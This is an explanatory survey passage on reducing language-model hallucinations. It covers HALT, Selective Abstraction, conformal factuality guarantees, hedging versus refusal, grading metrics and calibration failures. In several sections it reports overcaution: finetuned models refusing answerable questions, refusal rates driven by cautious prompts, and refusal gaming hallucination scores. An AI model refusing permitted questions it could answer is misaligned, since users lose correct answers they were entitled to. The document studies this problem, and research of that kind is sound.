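### Leaving out wrong facts and stopping at the first error

Franzmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, finetuned models on the correct parts of the models' own answers. They built the training examples in four steps:

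1. Show the pretrained model four sample answers and have it answer a new question.
2. Split the answer into fragments, such as single facts in a biography, steps in a maths solution or lines in a program.
3. Have a larger model, Llama3-405B, check the fragments against a correct solution or the person's Wikipedia article.
4. Remove what is wrong and finetune the model on the rest.

How much the last step removes depends on whether the fragments build on each other. Facts in a biography are mostly independent, so a wrong date of birth doesn't make the birthplace wrong, and the step removes only the date. In a proof or a program, everything after a mistake may depend on it, so the training answer stops just before the first error and ends with the words "Unsure from here".

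A developer can make the model more or less cautious by choosing which answers to train on. Franzmeyer and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by how much was correct. Less of a worse answer can be kept, so training on it makes the model more cautious. One of their examples asks what fraction of a rectangle a triangle with the same base and height fills. The most cautious training answer works out the triangle's area and stops. A less cautious one also gives the rectangle's area, and the least cautious reaches the answer, one half. However, training on the worst answers could produce a model that got almost nothing right.

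The training answer for a biography contains "Unsure from here" only if every fact was wrong, so when the date of birth is missing, a reader can't tell whether the model doubted it or just didn't mention it.

### How much correct content HALT keeps

Franzmeyer and colleagues trained one Llama3-70B model on biographies, maths, medical questions and coding, using a cautious setting. The share of correct fragments in its answers was 87%, compared with 51% after ordinary finetuning.

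The paper gives three different figures for the cautious model's completeness, which is the number of correct fragments divided by the number a full answer needs. The 25% in the results is absolute. The 53% in the summary is relative to ordinary finetuning, which implies that the ordinary model's completeness was about 47%. The 51% in the introduction has no stated baseline, but it can't be absolute, because the cautious model would then be more complete than the ordinary one.

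For every 100 fragments needed, the ordinary model therefore gives about 47 right and 45 wrong, and the HALT model about 25 right and 4 wrong. These counts are rough because they come from averages over four domains. HALT removes about nine in ten errors but loses nearly half the correct content. In the simulation of the utility tax, removing that many errors would also have removed about 73% of the correct answers. But HALT had an easier task, because the original model got 84% of medical fragments right and only 31% of biographical ones, so HALT could improve a lot just by saying less about people.

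The most useful comparison is with a model trained to answer fully or refuse. The table gives F1 scores for Llama3-70B trained on each domain separately. F1 is the harmonic mean of correctness and completeness, so it is low if either is low.

| Domain | Ordinary finetuning | Answer fully or refuse | HALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Maths | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Medical questions | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
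| Coding | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.41 |

HALT beats refusal in every domain. Its lead is largest in coding, where a model that can only answer fully or refuse has to withhold a whole program because of one bad line. It is clearly ahead of ordinary finetuning only on biographies. In the other domains, it mostly makes answers more correct but less complete. On medical questions, cutting answers short at random scored 0.82, so the model's choice of where to stop added nothing there by this measure.

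F1 also gives every fragment equal weight, so a maths solution that stops one step before the answer can still score well. When another language model compared HALT's answers with the original model's, it chose HALT's in 66% of the biographies where it picked a winner, but in only 42 to 45% of the cases in the other three domains.

In a variant of HALT for maths, medical questions and coding, Franzmeyer and colleagues trained Llama3-70B to keep the whole answer but label the first doubtful fragment and everything after it "Uncertain". The unmarked fragments were about as reliable as HALT's usual answers, and the full text was about as complete as with ordinary finetuning. This version is probably better for a programmer who can test the doubtful lines. The researchers left out biographies because a model could add any number of "Uncertain" facts to them.

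### Finding a level of detail the model can support

Leaving out a doubtful date also leaves out any part of it that the model has right. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked ChatGPT when Mark Bils was born and got three answers: 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. All three dates are wrong, but the year they share is correct.

Their method samples several answers and has a language model state the most specific thing they have in common, or "I don't know" if they share nothing useful. They tested it on 12,452 questions, each with correct answers at several levels of detail. For example, Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England are all correct answers for the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis.

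PaLM 2-M, an older Google model, was wrong on 50% of questions when it answered normally. Letting it say "I don't know" cut errors to between 35% and 37%, and so did combining its sampled answers. With the "I don't know" option, the model refused about 20% of the questions and gave a correct but less specific answer to 5%. With combined answers, it refused 7% and gave a correct but less specific answer to 20%. Under both methods, it gave a correct and fully specific answer to a little under 40% of the questions, so the less specific answers mostly replaced refusals, as intended.

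The same idea can set the level of detail for the little-known composer. Suppose the model gives his date of birth twenty times. Twelve answers are 12 March 1874, four are other days in 1874, three are in other years of the 1870s, and one is in 1868.

| Statement | Answers that fit | Confidence | Chosen at a threshold of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born on 12 March 1874 | 12 | 60% | 50% |
| Born in 1874 | 16 | 80% | 75% |
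| Born in the 1870s | 19 | 95% | 90% |
| Born in the nineteenth century | 20 | 100% | 97% |

Confidence cannot fall from one row of the table to the next, because each statement follows from the one above it. The rule is to give the most specific statement whose confidence is above the user's threshold. The 100% in the last row means only that the twenty answers agree on the century, and they could all be wrong.

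### Making the claims in a long answer vaguer

In February 2023, Google's chatbot Bard claimed in a public demonstration that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had done so nearly two decades earlier, and Google's parent company lost roughly $100 billion in market value after the mistake came out. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, point out that Bard's answer would have been correct, and still informative, if Bard had said only that the Webb telescope "has taken pictures of exoplanets".

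Their method, Selective Abstraction, makes this kind of change in four stages:

1. The model writes its answer as usual.
2. It splits the answer into atomic claims.
3. It states a confidence in each claim. If this is below the threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions and states a confidence in each. The system picks the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if there is none.
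4. The model joins the chosen claims into a fluent text.

The model needs no retraining. In a manual check of 582 steps from one version to the next, the new version was less specific and followed logically from the previous one in 96% of cases.

Goren and colleagues tested five models on biographies and on LongFact. They measured the error rate at each level of retained information and averaged it over all levels. Making doubtful claims vaguer lowered this average by 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact, compared with deleting the same claims. The largest drop was for GPT-5.2 on biographies, from 11.6% to 7.5%.

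Much of the benefit seems to come from handling claims one at a time. The model's average error was only slightly higher when it rewrote each doubtful claim without a series of versions to choose from. Asking it from the start to answer at a level of detail that matched its uncertainty worked less well. For the same amount of information retained, the error rate was about 12 percentage points higher on biographies and 10 points higher on LongFact.

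On ten biographies by the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the extra stages of Selective Abstraction raised the average time from 109 seconds to 281. Letting the model reason for longer instead took 231 seconds and cut the error rate only from 81% to 79%. Selective Abstraction with a threshold of 80% cut the error rate to 64% and kept 76% of the information.

### How to guarantee an error rate

A confidence threshold of 90% doesn't ensure that 90% of the statements are true, because the model may be overconfident. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the threshold using questions with known answers. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) adapted it to text, using the fact that a vaguer statement is true in more cases. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is true whichever Kentucky farm he was born on. The method makes answers just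 vague enough to be true as often as required.

For composers' birth dates and a target of 90%, it works like this:

1. Take 99 composers whose dates of birth are known, and have the model produce statements from the exact day to the century, with a confidence for each. The last option is to say nothing, which can't be wrong.
2. For each composer, find the lowest threshold at which the chosen statement is true and remains true at all higher thresholds.
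3. Sort these 99 thresholds from lowest to highest and take the 90th.
4. Use that threshold for every new composer.

With *n* known cases and a permitted error rate *α*, the threshold to use is the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. If the 90th threshold is 0.93, the model's answer is that the composer from Graz was born in the 1870s.

The proof uses the new composer's own lowest safe threshold, which is unknown. If he is the same kind of case as the other 99, his threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among theirs. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th lowest of theirs, in which case the statement is true.

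The guarantee depends on the new question being the same kind of case as the known ones, a condition called exchangeability. If a developer sets the threshold using famous composers and users ask about obscure ones, the error rate may be much higher than 10%. Even when the condition holds, the 90% is an average over all questions, so the model could be right 99% of the time about famous composers and far less often about the rest. The guarantee also requires that the known cases were fact-checked correctly.

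The guarantee does not, however, require the model's confidence to be accurate. If the model's confidence separates true statements from false ones poorly, the procedure picks a higher threshold and the guarantee still holds, but the answers become vaguer. Content is lost, as it is when a model with poor discrimination refuses.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested a method that deletes claims from GPT-4's answers. The share of biographies with no false claims rose from 30% to 80%, and the share of fully correct maths answers rose from 75% to 95%. They report that the method kept most claims.

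Goren and colleagues use a similar procedure to control the share of false claims. The error rate was close to the target on average, though it varied between runs. It also stayed roughly on target when they set the threshold on LongFact and tested it on biographies. Their proof relies on claims being exchangeable, which is doubtful because claims in the same answer are often wrong together. The real margin of error is therefore probably wider than the one they calculate.

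Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, combine such a guarantee with sampled answers. They draw 100 answers to each question from Llama3-8B, start with the most common one and add the others in order of similarity to it. For example, if the most common date for Brexit is 2020, they add 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often. GPT-4o then writes a statement that covers the chosen answers and excludes the rest. Because GPT-4o doesn't always make each statement vaguer than the last, they use a statistical test to pick a setting that is guaranteed, with a chosen probability, to keep the error rate below a target. On two question sets, accuracy on new questions stayed within the guaranteed range.

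### Whether the vaguer answers tell the reader anything

None of these guarantees prevents a model from being right almost every time by saying almost nothing. Under the grading instructions that Jiang and colleagues use, "Somebody wrote it" counts as a correct answer to who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. They report that their small model was more accurate than GPT-4o on SimpleQA, but with such lenient grading, this doesn't show that the small model told users more.

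They finetuned a model to make claims vaguer on request, but some of its rewrites contain almost no information. At a high level of confidence, it turned one person's exact date of birth into "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". It also replaced the actor Tim Whitnall's date of birth with a statement that no information about it is available, which is a new confident error, like the one LoGU's model made about Aegon's parents. Other rewrites work well. The claim that the film director Tadashi Imai died in 1999 became "between the 1960s and 2000", which is true, as he died in 1991.

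A fair test has to give vague answers less credit. Yona, Aharoni and Geva use a score that shrinks by a constant factor for each step away from the most specific answer. Combining sampled answers scored higher than ordinary answering, and allowing "I don't know" scored lower. They also warn that vague answers are easier to guess. A model could answer "Russia" for anyone with a Russian-sounding name and get credit for knowing something about the person.

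Goren and colleagues measure information by how far a claim narrows down the possibilities:

information = 1 − log(number of people the claim fits) / log(number of all people)

Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.4 million people. Of these, 20,313 were born in London, so "born in London" scores 0.39. The less specific "born in England" fits 135,340 people and scores 0.28.

The same formula applies to the composer. If a fifth of the people in the database were born in the nineteenth century, spread evenly over its days, the exact date has an information score of 0.74, the year 0.38, the decade 0.24 and the century 0.10. Suppose a true statement gains its information score and a false one loses 1 point. The exact date then averages 0.6 × 0.74 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.04 points, the year 0.10, the decade 0.18 and the century 0.10, so the decade is the best choice. It remains the best choice as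 long as the penalty for a false statement is between about 0.6 and 2.6 points. Below that range the exact date is best, and above it the century is best.

A fixed threshold can miss this. A 50% threshold selects the exact date because it depends only on whether a statement is likely enough, not on what a vaguer one would gain. The formula also has a weakness, which is that it measures how unusual a fact is rather than how much anyone needs it. For example, someone who wants to know whether the composer could have met Brahms gains little from the exact date.

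The published examples of Selective Abstraction suggest that a moderate threshold loses little correct information. The table compares each original answer with its version at the lower of two thresholds. The last column multiplies the information kept by the share of claims that are true, on a scale where the whole original answer is 100.

| Answer | False claims | Information kept | Correct information |
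|---|---|---|---|
| Biography of George Cukor, film director | 70% → 38% | 68% | 30 → 42 |
| Biography of Darrius Heyward-Bey, American footballer | 59% → 46% | 74% | 41 → 40 |
| The Ice Bucket Challenge | 55% → 35% | 67% | 45 → 43 |
| The 1967 Marburg virus outbreak | 26% → 14% | 83% | 74 → 72 |

The estimates in the last column are probably too favourable to the vaguer versions, because they assume that true and false claims are equally informative. Still, making a false claim vaguer can make it true and so add correct information, which deleting claims can never do. At the higher threshold, the estimates fall to 15, 23, 37 and 45, and Cukor's biography includes the sentence "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult."

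Errors also remain when the model is confident in them. At the lower threshold, Cukor's biography still gives his date of death as 11 August 1993, more than ten years too late.

To see whether people would find the vaguer answers useful, Goren and colleagues had language models compare 100 unlabeled pairs, each containing an original answer and a vaguer version. The models, which could look up facts, judged which answer would be more helpful to the person asking. They chose the vaguer answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. A human judge agreed with the models on 25 of the 30 pairs that both rated.

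The result was reversed for GPT-5.2, the strongest of the five models. The original answer won 12 pairs and the vaguer answer won 3. In many of those 12 pairs, the two answers were about equally correct, so the vaguer one had only lost detail. This is weak evidence, with 20 pairs per model, but it suggests that more accurate models have to be more selective about which claims they make vaguer.

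## Measuring what is recovered and which errors return

Most experiments so far compare a hedging model with one that answers without hedging. To learn whether hedging is better than refusing, a researcher has to run a hedging model and a refusing model on the same questions and count the correct answers that only the hedging model gives, its hedged wrong answers, and its unhedged wrong answers.

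Suppose a well-calibrated model faces 1,000 questions.

| Confidence | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 380 | 20 |
| 60% | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 240 |

If the model refuses the 600 questions on which its confidence is below 75%, it gives 380 correct answers and 20 confident errors, and withholds 240 correct answers. If it hedges its answers to those 600 questions instead, it recovers the 240 correct answers but adds 360 hedged errors. The number of confident errors stays at 20 only if the model hedges all 360. If it omits the hedge from one in ten, confident errors rise from 20 to 56.

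A small failure rate matters this much because there are 18 hedged errors for every original confident one. Under the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, a user with a threshold of 0.75 loses 3 points for each error they rely on, so they would lose 108 points by relying on the 36 errors with missing hedges.

Most of the added errors come from the 20% group, which adds 240 errors and only 60 correct answers. A model that hedged its answers to the 60% group and refused the 20% group would recover 180 correct answers, with 120 hedged errors. With the same one-in-ten failure rate, it would make 32 confident errors. The three counts are therefore worth reporting separately for each level of confidence.

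The original model should answer the questions too. Training can change a model's answers, so a correct answer that appears only in the hedging model's output may be one the refusing model would have gotten wrong if it had answered.

### What the usual metrics leave out

The next table compares four ways of handling the same 1,000 questions. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones per hundred questions. Calibration error and AUROC cover only the answers given, and unhedged answers count as 100% confident.

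| Policy | Accuracy | Accuracy on attempted questions | Net score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything flatly | 62% | 62% | 24 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Refuse below 75% | 38% | 95% | 36 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Hedge with accurate numbers | 62% | 62% | 24 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Mark every answer "62%" | 62% | 62% | 24 | 0 | 0.50 |

Both hedging policies have zero calibration error, although marking every answer "62%" doesn't help the reader choose which answers to check. Accuracy on attempted questions favours the refusing model, which could raise its score to 100% by answering one easy question and refusing the other 999. The flat model and both hedging models have the same accuracy and net score, because a grader who checks only whether the answer is right ignores the hedge.

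AUROC identifies useful hedges, but it doesn't show how useful they are at a particular threshold. Even with an AUROC of 0.86, refusing whenever stated confidence is below 75% loses 39% of the correct answers. AUROC also changes little when hedges are missing. Counting the 36 unhedged errors as 95% confident lowers it from 0.86 to 0.80 but nearly triples the number of confident errors.

### How graders count a hedged answer

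Some graders make the opposite mistake and count a hedged answer as a refusal. Wen and colleagues classify expressing uncertainty as a form of abstention and note that some systems use a threshold to turn partial abstention into a yes-or-no decision. This could remove the 240 regained answers from the results.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* lists R-Tuning among methods of training a model to refuse, but in the version used there, each training example contains the correct answer followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure". A reader would see "I am unsure" as a hedge on the answer, but a grader who treats it as a refusal discards the answer.

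Even plain refusals can be easy to miss. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests open models under stated scoring rules. In one format, 12.7% of replies contained a refusal in the first sentence and another 7.7% contained one only later, so a grader who read just the first sentence would miss more than a third of the refusals. For three of the model families, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, nearly every refusal came after the first sentence.

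A grading template in *Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) gives 5 points to a confident correct answer, 4 to an unsure correct one, 3 to "I don't know", 2 to an unsure wrong answer and 1 to a confident wrong one. The order is the same as in OpenAI's rules, but the scores are evenly spaced.

The best policy depends on those steps. On the 1,000 questions, refusing below 75% averages 3.72 points. Hedging everything below 75% averages 3.60, because 240 answers gain a point relative to refusing and 360 lose one. Hedging the 60% group and refusing the 20% group scores highest, at 3.78. On this scale, a hedged answer is better than a refusal only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. That threshold may be too strict for readers who can check answers easily and too lenient for those who can't.

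### Comparing methods at the same error rate

A utility-error curve shows how many correct answers a model can keep at each error rate. To draw one, a researcher releases the answers in order of confidence, highest first, and plots the share of all questions answered correctly against the share answered wrongly. For the 1,000 questions, releasing only the 95% group gives 38% right and 2% wrong. Adding the 60% group gives 56% right and 14% wrong, and adding the rest gives 62% right and 38% wrong.

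Suppose a developer finetunes this model to refuse, and it then gets 50% of all questions right and 10% wrong. Its accuracy on attempted questions rises from 62% to 83%, but the original model could match that by answering only the 400 questions it is surest of and a random two-thirds of the 60% group. It would then get 380 + 120 = 500 right and 20 + 80 = 100 wrong. The finetuned model is therefore on the original's curve, which means that training has made it answer fewer questions without making it better at choosing which ones to answer.

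Yona and colleagues say that many reported reductions in hallucination only move a model along an existing curve, giving up correct answers in exchange for fewer errors. They ask researchers to show that a new method keeps more correct answers than the baseline at the same error rate, and to publish the whole curve instead of a calibration error, an AUROC or a single result. They also want tests for side effects, since a model trained to refuse questions about rare facts may become evasive about common ones, or less helpful with code and creative writing.

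A model that states its confidence as a number produces a curve, because each reader's threshold picks a point on it, while a model that refuses produces a single point. If the curve passes above that point, an application could use the stated confidence to refuse more accurately than the refusing model does, and other readers could still see the remaining answers. Missing hedges lower the part of the curve that matters most to cautious readers. With 36 missing hedges, a reader who accepts only answers stated with 95% confidence gets errors on 5.6% of the questions instead of 2%, and no stricter threshold can filter out the added errors.

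A single refusal rate may also reflect the prompt more than the model. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), GPT-4o refused 72% of SimpleQA questions under a prompt that urged caution and 35% under a neutral one. But under both prompts, all the models tested were more likely to refuse questions they would have got wrong than ones they would have got right.

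Training a model to refuse unanswerable questions often makes it refuse more answerable ones too, without improving the trade-off between the two. *DeclineCraft* compares three models finetuned to refuse with 40 configurations of other models. When the models could use documents from a single search, finetuning raised the share of unanswerable questions that the smallest Trust-Align model refused from 36% to 89%, but the finetuned model attempted only 44% of the answerable ones. All three finetuned models were on or near the best trade-offs that the other configurations already offered.

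Ordinary instruction finetuning can have a similar drawback. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that it made smaller Gemma models more accurate but also more likely to refuse, an effect that faded only in the largest models. The paper measures this tradeoff as the rise in wrongful refusals per point of accuracy gained. In another test, models refused 34.5% of answerable questions. Users may therefore get fewer correct answers from a more capable model if it refuses more often.

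Some evidence suggests that models don't fully use the information they have about their own answers when they refuse. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* compares refusals with a ranking by P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. At the same number of questions answered, the models' refusals discarded more correct answers on average than the ranking did. This result is fragile because it depended on the model and on how the researchers coded refusals. A second signal, P(IK), which estimates whether the model knows the answer, did not clearly do better than the refusals.

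### Plain refusal and stated confidence trained on the same questions

An early experiment comes close to a direct comparison. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) finetuned LLaMA2-Chat-13B, an open-weight model that is now very old, on 8,000 TriviaQA questions. They counted a question as known if at least one of ten sampled answers was right. Every version of the model learned to apologise and refuse when a question was unknown.

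On the known questions, the plain-refusal version learned to give a correct answer without expressing a level of confidence. A second version learned to begin its answer with a phrase ranging from "I'm really not sure about this, but" to "I'm absolutely certain that", depending on how many of the ten answers were right. A third version used a percentage instead of a phrase.

The researchers then compared each version with the original model. Over-conservativeness is the share of the original's correctly answered questions that the new version refuses. Prudence is the share it refuses of the questions neither model answers correctly. All figures are percentages.

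| Test | Measure | Plain refusal | Confidence in words | Confidence as a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Prudence | 47.7 | 58.9 | 61.1 |
| TriviaQA | Over-conservativeness | 9.9 | 10.7 | 12.4 |
| TriviaQA | Accuracy | 71.3 | 73.3 | 69.8 |
| Non-AmbigQA | Prudence | 31.0 | 51.1 | 47.3 |
| Non-AmbigQA | Over-conservativeness | 9.8 | 13.6 | 12.2 |
| Non-AmbigQA | Accuracy | 47.5 | 49.5 | 47.0 |
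| Unknowable questions | Prudence | 34.2 | 79.9 | 87.3 |
| Familiar questions | Over-conservativeness | 8.0 | 3.6 | 5.1 |

On TriviaQA, stating confidence did not reduce the number of correct answers lost to refusal. The original model got 73.7% of the questions right, so out of every hundred questions, the plain version refused about 7.3 that the original had answered correctly, the verbal version 7.9 and the numerical version 9.1. The versions that stated confidence were better at refusing questions they couldn't answer. The verbal version scored 11 points higher than the plain one on prudence and less than one point higher on over-conservativeness.

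A stricter plain-refusal version might have closed some of that gap, since it too would have refused more. But strictness alone couldn't explain why the versions that stated confidence refused far more of the unknowable questions and fewer of the familiar ones. The unknowable questions asked who wrote particular scientific papers published in 2023, after the model's training, and the familiar ones were easy questions that the model had written and could answer. Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the training labels, which distinguish a question the model gets right nine times in ten from one it gets right two times in ten.

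The plain version was also unusually lenient. Its training counted a question as "known" if at least one answer in ten was correct, so it learned to answer without hedging even when it was usually wrong. In the 1,000-question example, this training would have taught it to answer all three groups. A version that refused below 75% would have lost many more correct answers, leaving more to recover by hedging.

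The researchers didn't count hedged wrong answers separately from flat ones, which is the count that matters most for hedging. They marked a response "wrong" if it contained neither the correct answer nor a stock phrase of refusal, such as "I apologize" or "not familiar with", so a wrong answer that began "I'm really not sure about this, but" counted the same as a flat one. They also didn't test whether the stated confidences were calibrated.

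A test for side effects used 1,320 requests for things such as summaries, emails and code. GPT-4 rated the original model's responses 8.62 out of 10 for helpfulness and the verbal version's 8.61, so the training seems to have done little harm outside factual questions.

### Few later comparisons

Newer studies mostly compare ways of refusing with each other, or hedged answers with unhedged ones. Terven and colleagues test refusal training, prompting and selecting answers by confidence under a single evaluation rule. They did this partly because earlier results came from different data, graders and training settings, and so were not directly comparable. Their rule scores a choice between answering and saying "I don't know", so it has no category for hedged answers.

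The closest tests on long answers don't compare hedging with refusing. HALT beat refusal training, but it cuts answers short instead of hedging them. LoGU counts claims, but it compares marking doubtful ones with answering as usual. A study that trained a modern model to hedge and, separately, to refuse, and reported all three counts for each, would be more informative than another comparison with answering as usual.

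### How current models trade answers for refusals

SimpleQA Verified is a set of short factual questions with checked answers. Yona and colleagues plotted published results for frontier models on it and found that most rarely refused, so nearly every question they didn't get right became an error. The models that refused often made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, and no model did well on both. Yona and colleagues take this as a sign of poor discrimination, but the evidence is weak because a model that refuses often may know less than the others.

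Newer results come from AA-Omniscience v1.1. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model gets 3,000 questions once, with no tools and no answer options. The hallucination rate is the number of errors divided by the number of all responses that aren't correct, including refusals and partial answers.

Google's Gemini 4 models have some of the lowest rates, at 4% for Argon and 11% for the newer Carbon. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy and net score imply a rate of about 69%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, and ranks Astra second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. So the most accurate models still guess more than half the time when they don't know the answer.

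These percentages measure wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and refusals combined, not as a share of all questions. Claude Fable 5.1 has a rate of 69% but gets about 22% of all questions wrong. The rate can also rise when a model improves. A model with 60 right, 10 wrong and 30 refused has a rate of 25%. If it learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to refuse, it still makes 10 errors but refuses only 10 questions, so its rate doubles to 50%.

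A low hallucination rate can also result from refusing to answer. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. In the company's overall index of model intelligence, accuracy on this benchmark counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%. A model that refused every question would earn 5 of those 15 points, as many as one that answered every question and got half right.

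The net score is harder to raise by refusing, since refusing everything scores zero. When the benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that frontier models scored only slightly above zero. Artificial Analysis (2026) has since removed questions that had become too easy, and on this version Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, Claude Opus 5.5 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 46. Models have clearly improved, but we can't tell from the score how much of the gain comes from knowing more and how much from refusing better.

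The published figures allow a rough comparison at equal error rates. To match Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Fable 5.1 would have to withhold about four in five of its wrong answers while losing no more than 14% of its correct ones. If its confidence in right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, that would require an AUROC of about 0.91, which is above the range Yona and colleagues report for factual questions. A confidence threshold would therefore probably leave Claude with fewer correct answers than Gemini at Gemini's error rate. With good hedges, Claude could instead keep all of its correct answers (68%), and the benefit to readers would depend on how many of its wrong answers (22%) carried a warning.

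## How stated confidence fails, and how to detect it

A hedge is useful only if the model attaches it to the answers most likely to be wrong. A model can learn to hedge convincingly without doing this, and the problem often doesn't show up in average scores.

### Hedging everything, or hedging by fame

The simplest failure is to give every answer the same confidence. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, finetuning was meant to teach the open-weight model OLMo 3 7B to state calibrated confidence, but two of the three finetuned versions wrote "29%" for about 99% of their answers. Models that haven't been trained to state confidence tend to give very high values instead. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which models of 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Counting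 the distinct values a model uses is enough to detect either failure.

Hedging based on surface cues is harder to spot. Yona and colleagues warn that a model might learn to hedge whenever a question names someone obscure, whether or not it is uncertain. Such a model would do well on a test that mixes famous and obscure subjects, because models are less accurate on the obscure ones. Comparing answers about equally obscure subjects would expose the problem.

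*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports that models typically rated their confidence 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure subjects, confidence was slightly higher when the model had known the fact beforehand, but this prior knowledge explained only about 2% of the variation in confidence. Claude's confidence followed fame and knowledge about equally, while that of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama followed fame more closely than knowledge.

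A model can also be far less accurate when it chooses a popular option, without being much less confident. In multiple-choice tests reported in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 however popular the chosen option was, while accuracy fell from 45% for the least popular choices to 3% for the most popular.

Another test is whether a model's reports about itself fit its own record better than they fit other models. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked models which of two names they recognised better. Their rankings correlated at about 0.6 with how widely a panel of models knew each name, but at about zero with their own record on names they demonstrably knew. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) likewise found that models' descriptions of themselves fitted other models about as well as they fitted the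 models that wrote them.

The OLMo 3 experiments included a version of this test for refusals. A model finetuned on labels from its own answers chose what to refuse no better than one finetuned on another model's labels. It had learned which questions are hard in general. That knowledge is useful, but it can't identify an easy question that this particular model gets wrong. Qwen2.5-7B gained a little from its own labels, so training on a model's own answers sometimes helps, though the near-random lists of doubtful claims in long answers show that it often doesn't.

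### Confidence that follows commitment

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, by Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind, tests whether a model's stated confidence reflects its chance of being right or its readiness to stand by its answer. The model first answers a question and rates its confidence, without being told that it will later be able to refuse. It then sees its answer again and chooses between giving it to a user and replying "I don't know". Kumaran calculated how well the same ratings predicted that choice and how well they predicted correctness.

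Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the AUROC for the choice was on average 0.16 higher than the AUROC for correctness, which ranged from 0.51 to 0.77. The eight models included GPT-4o and four reasoning models, among them Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. The gap was about as large with reasoning as without it.

The gap alone doesn't prove that the ratings measure commitment. If a model refuses whenever its rating falls below a cutoff, the rating will predict refusals better than it predicts correctness, even if it is only a noisy estimate of whether the answer is correct. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that could be predicted from the probability the model had assigned to its answer. In the non-reasoning models, what remained still predicted refusals (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). The argument is weaker for reasoning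 models, because their answer probabilities often predicted correctness less well than their ratings did.

Gemma 4 31B's internal activations fit the same account. A simple classifier could predict whether the model would later refuse (AUROC 0.94) from its activations just after it had answered, before it had the option to refuse. Whether the answer was correct was much harder to predict from the activations (AUROC 0.66).

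An earlier experiment shows that confidence nevertheless affects what models do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B 500 multiple-choice questions with an option to refuse. They raised or lowered its confidence by activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's activations as it runs. The model refused 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. About two-thirds of the effect came from shifting confidence between the answers and the refusal option, and another quarter came from changing how much confidence the model needed before it answered.

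The two findings are compatible, since a model can base its refusals on confidence that poorly predicts whether its answers are correct. At the low-confidence extreme, Gemma gave about 20 right and 14 wrong answers per hundred questions, so 59.2% of its answers were correct. At the high-confidence extreme, it gave about 50 right and 43 wrong, so 53.7% were correct. Lowering the model's confidence therefore made it withhold about as many correct answers as wrong ones.

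GPT-4o did slightly better without steering. When Kumaran and colleagues let it refuse and urged caution in the prompt, its wrong answers fell from 36 to 13 per hundred questions, and its correct answers fell from 64 to 30.

An application that can read the probability a model assigns to its answer can use that instead of the written confidence, but this is risky for reasoning models. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that in one 8-billion-parameter model, a high answer probability was a sign of a correct answer when reasoning was turned off, but a sign of an error when it was turned on. A more direct remedy for reasoning models is to reward them for honest stated confidence, checked against known answers, as RLCR does.

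### Ignoring the stated threshold

The scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues works only if the model compares its confidence with the threshold in the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tests whether models do this, using 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt states an equivalent rule, in which a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and refusing scores the threshold *t*.

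At a threshold of 0.75, the models refused 20% of the questions. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%, but the models still didn't follow the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased refusals. Instead, the refusal rate fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

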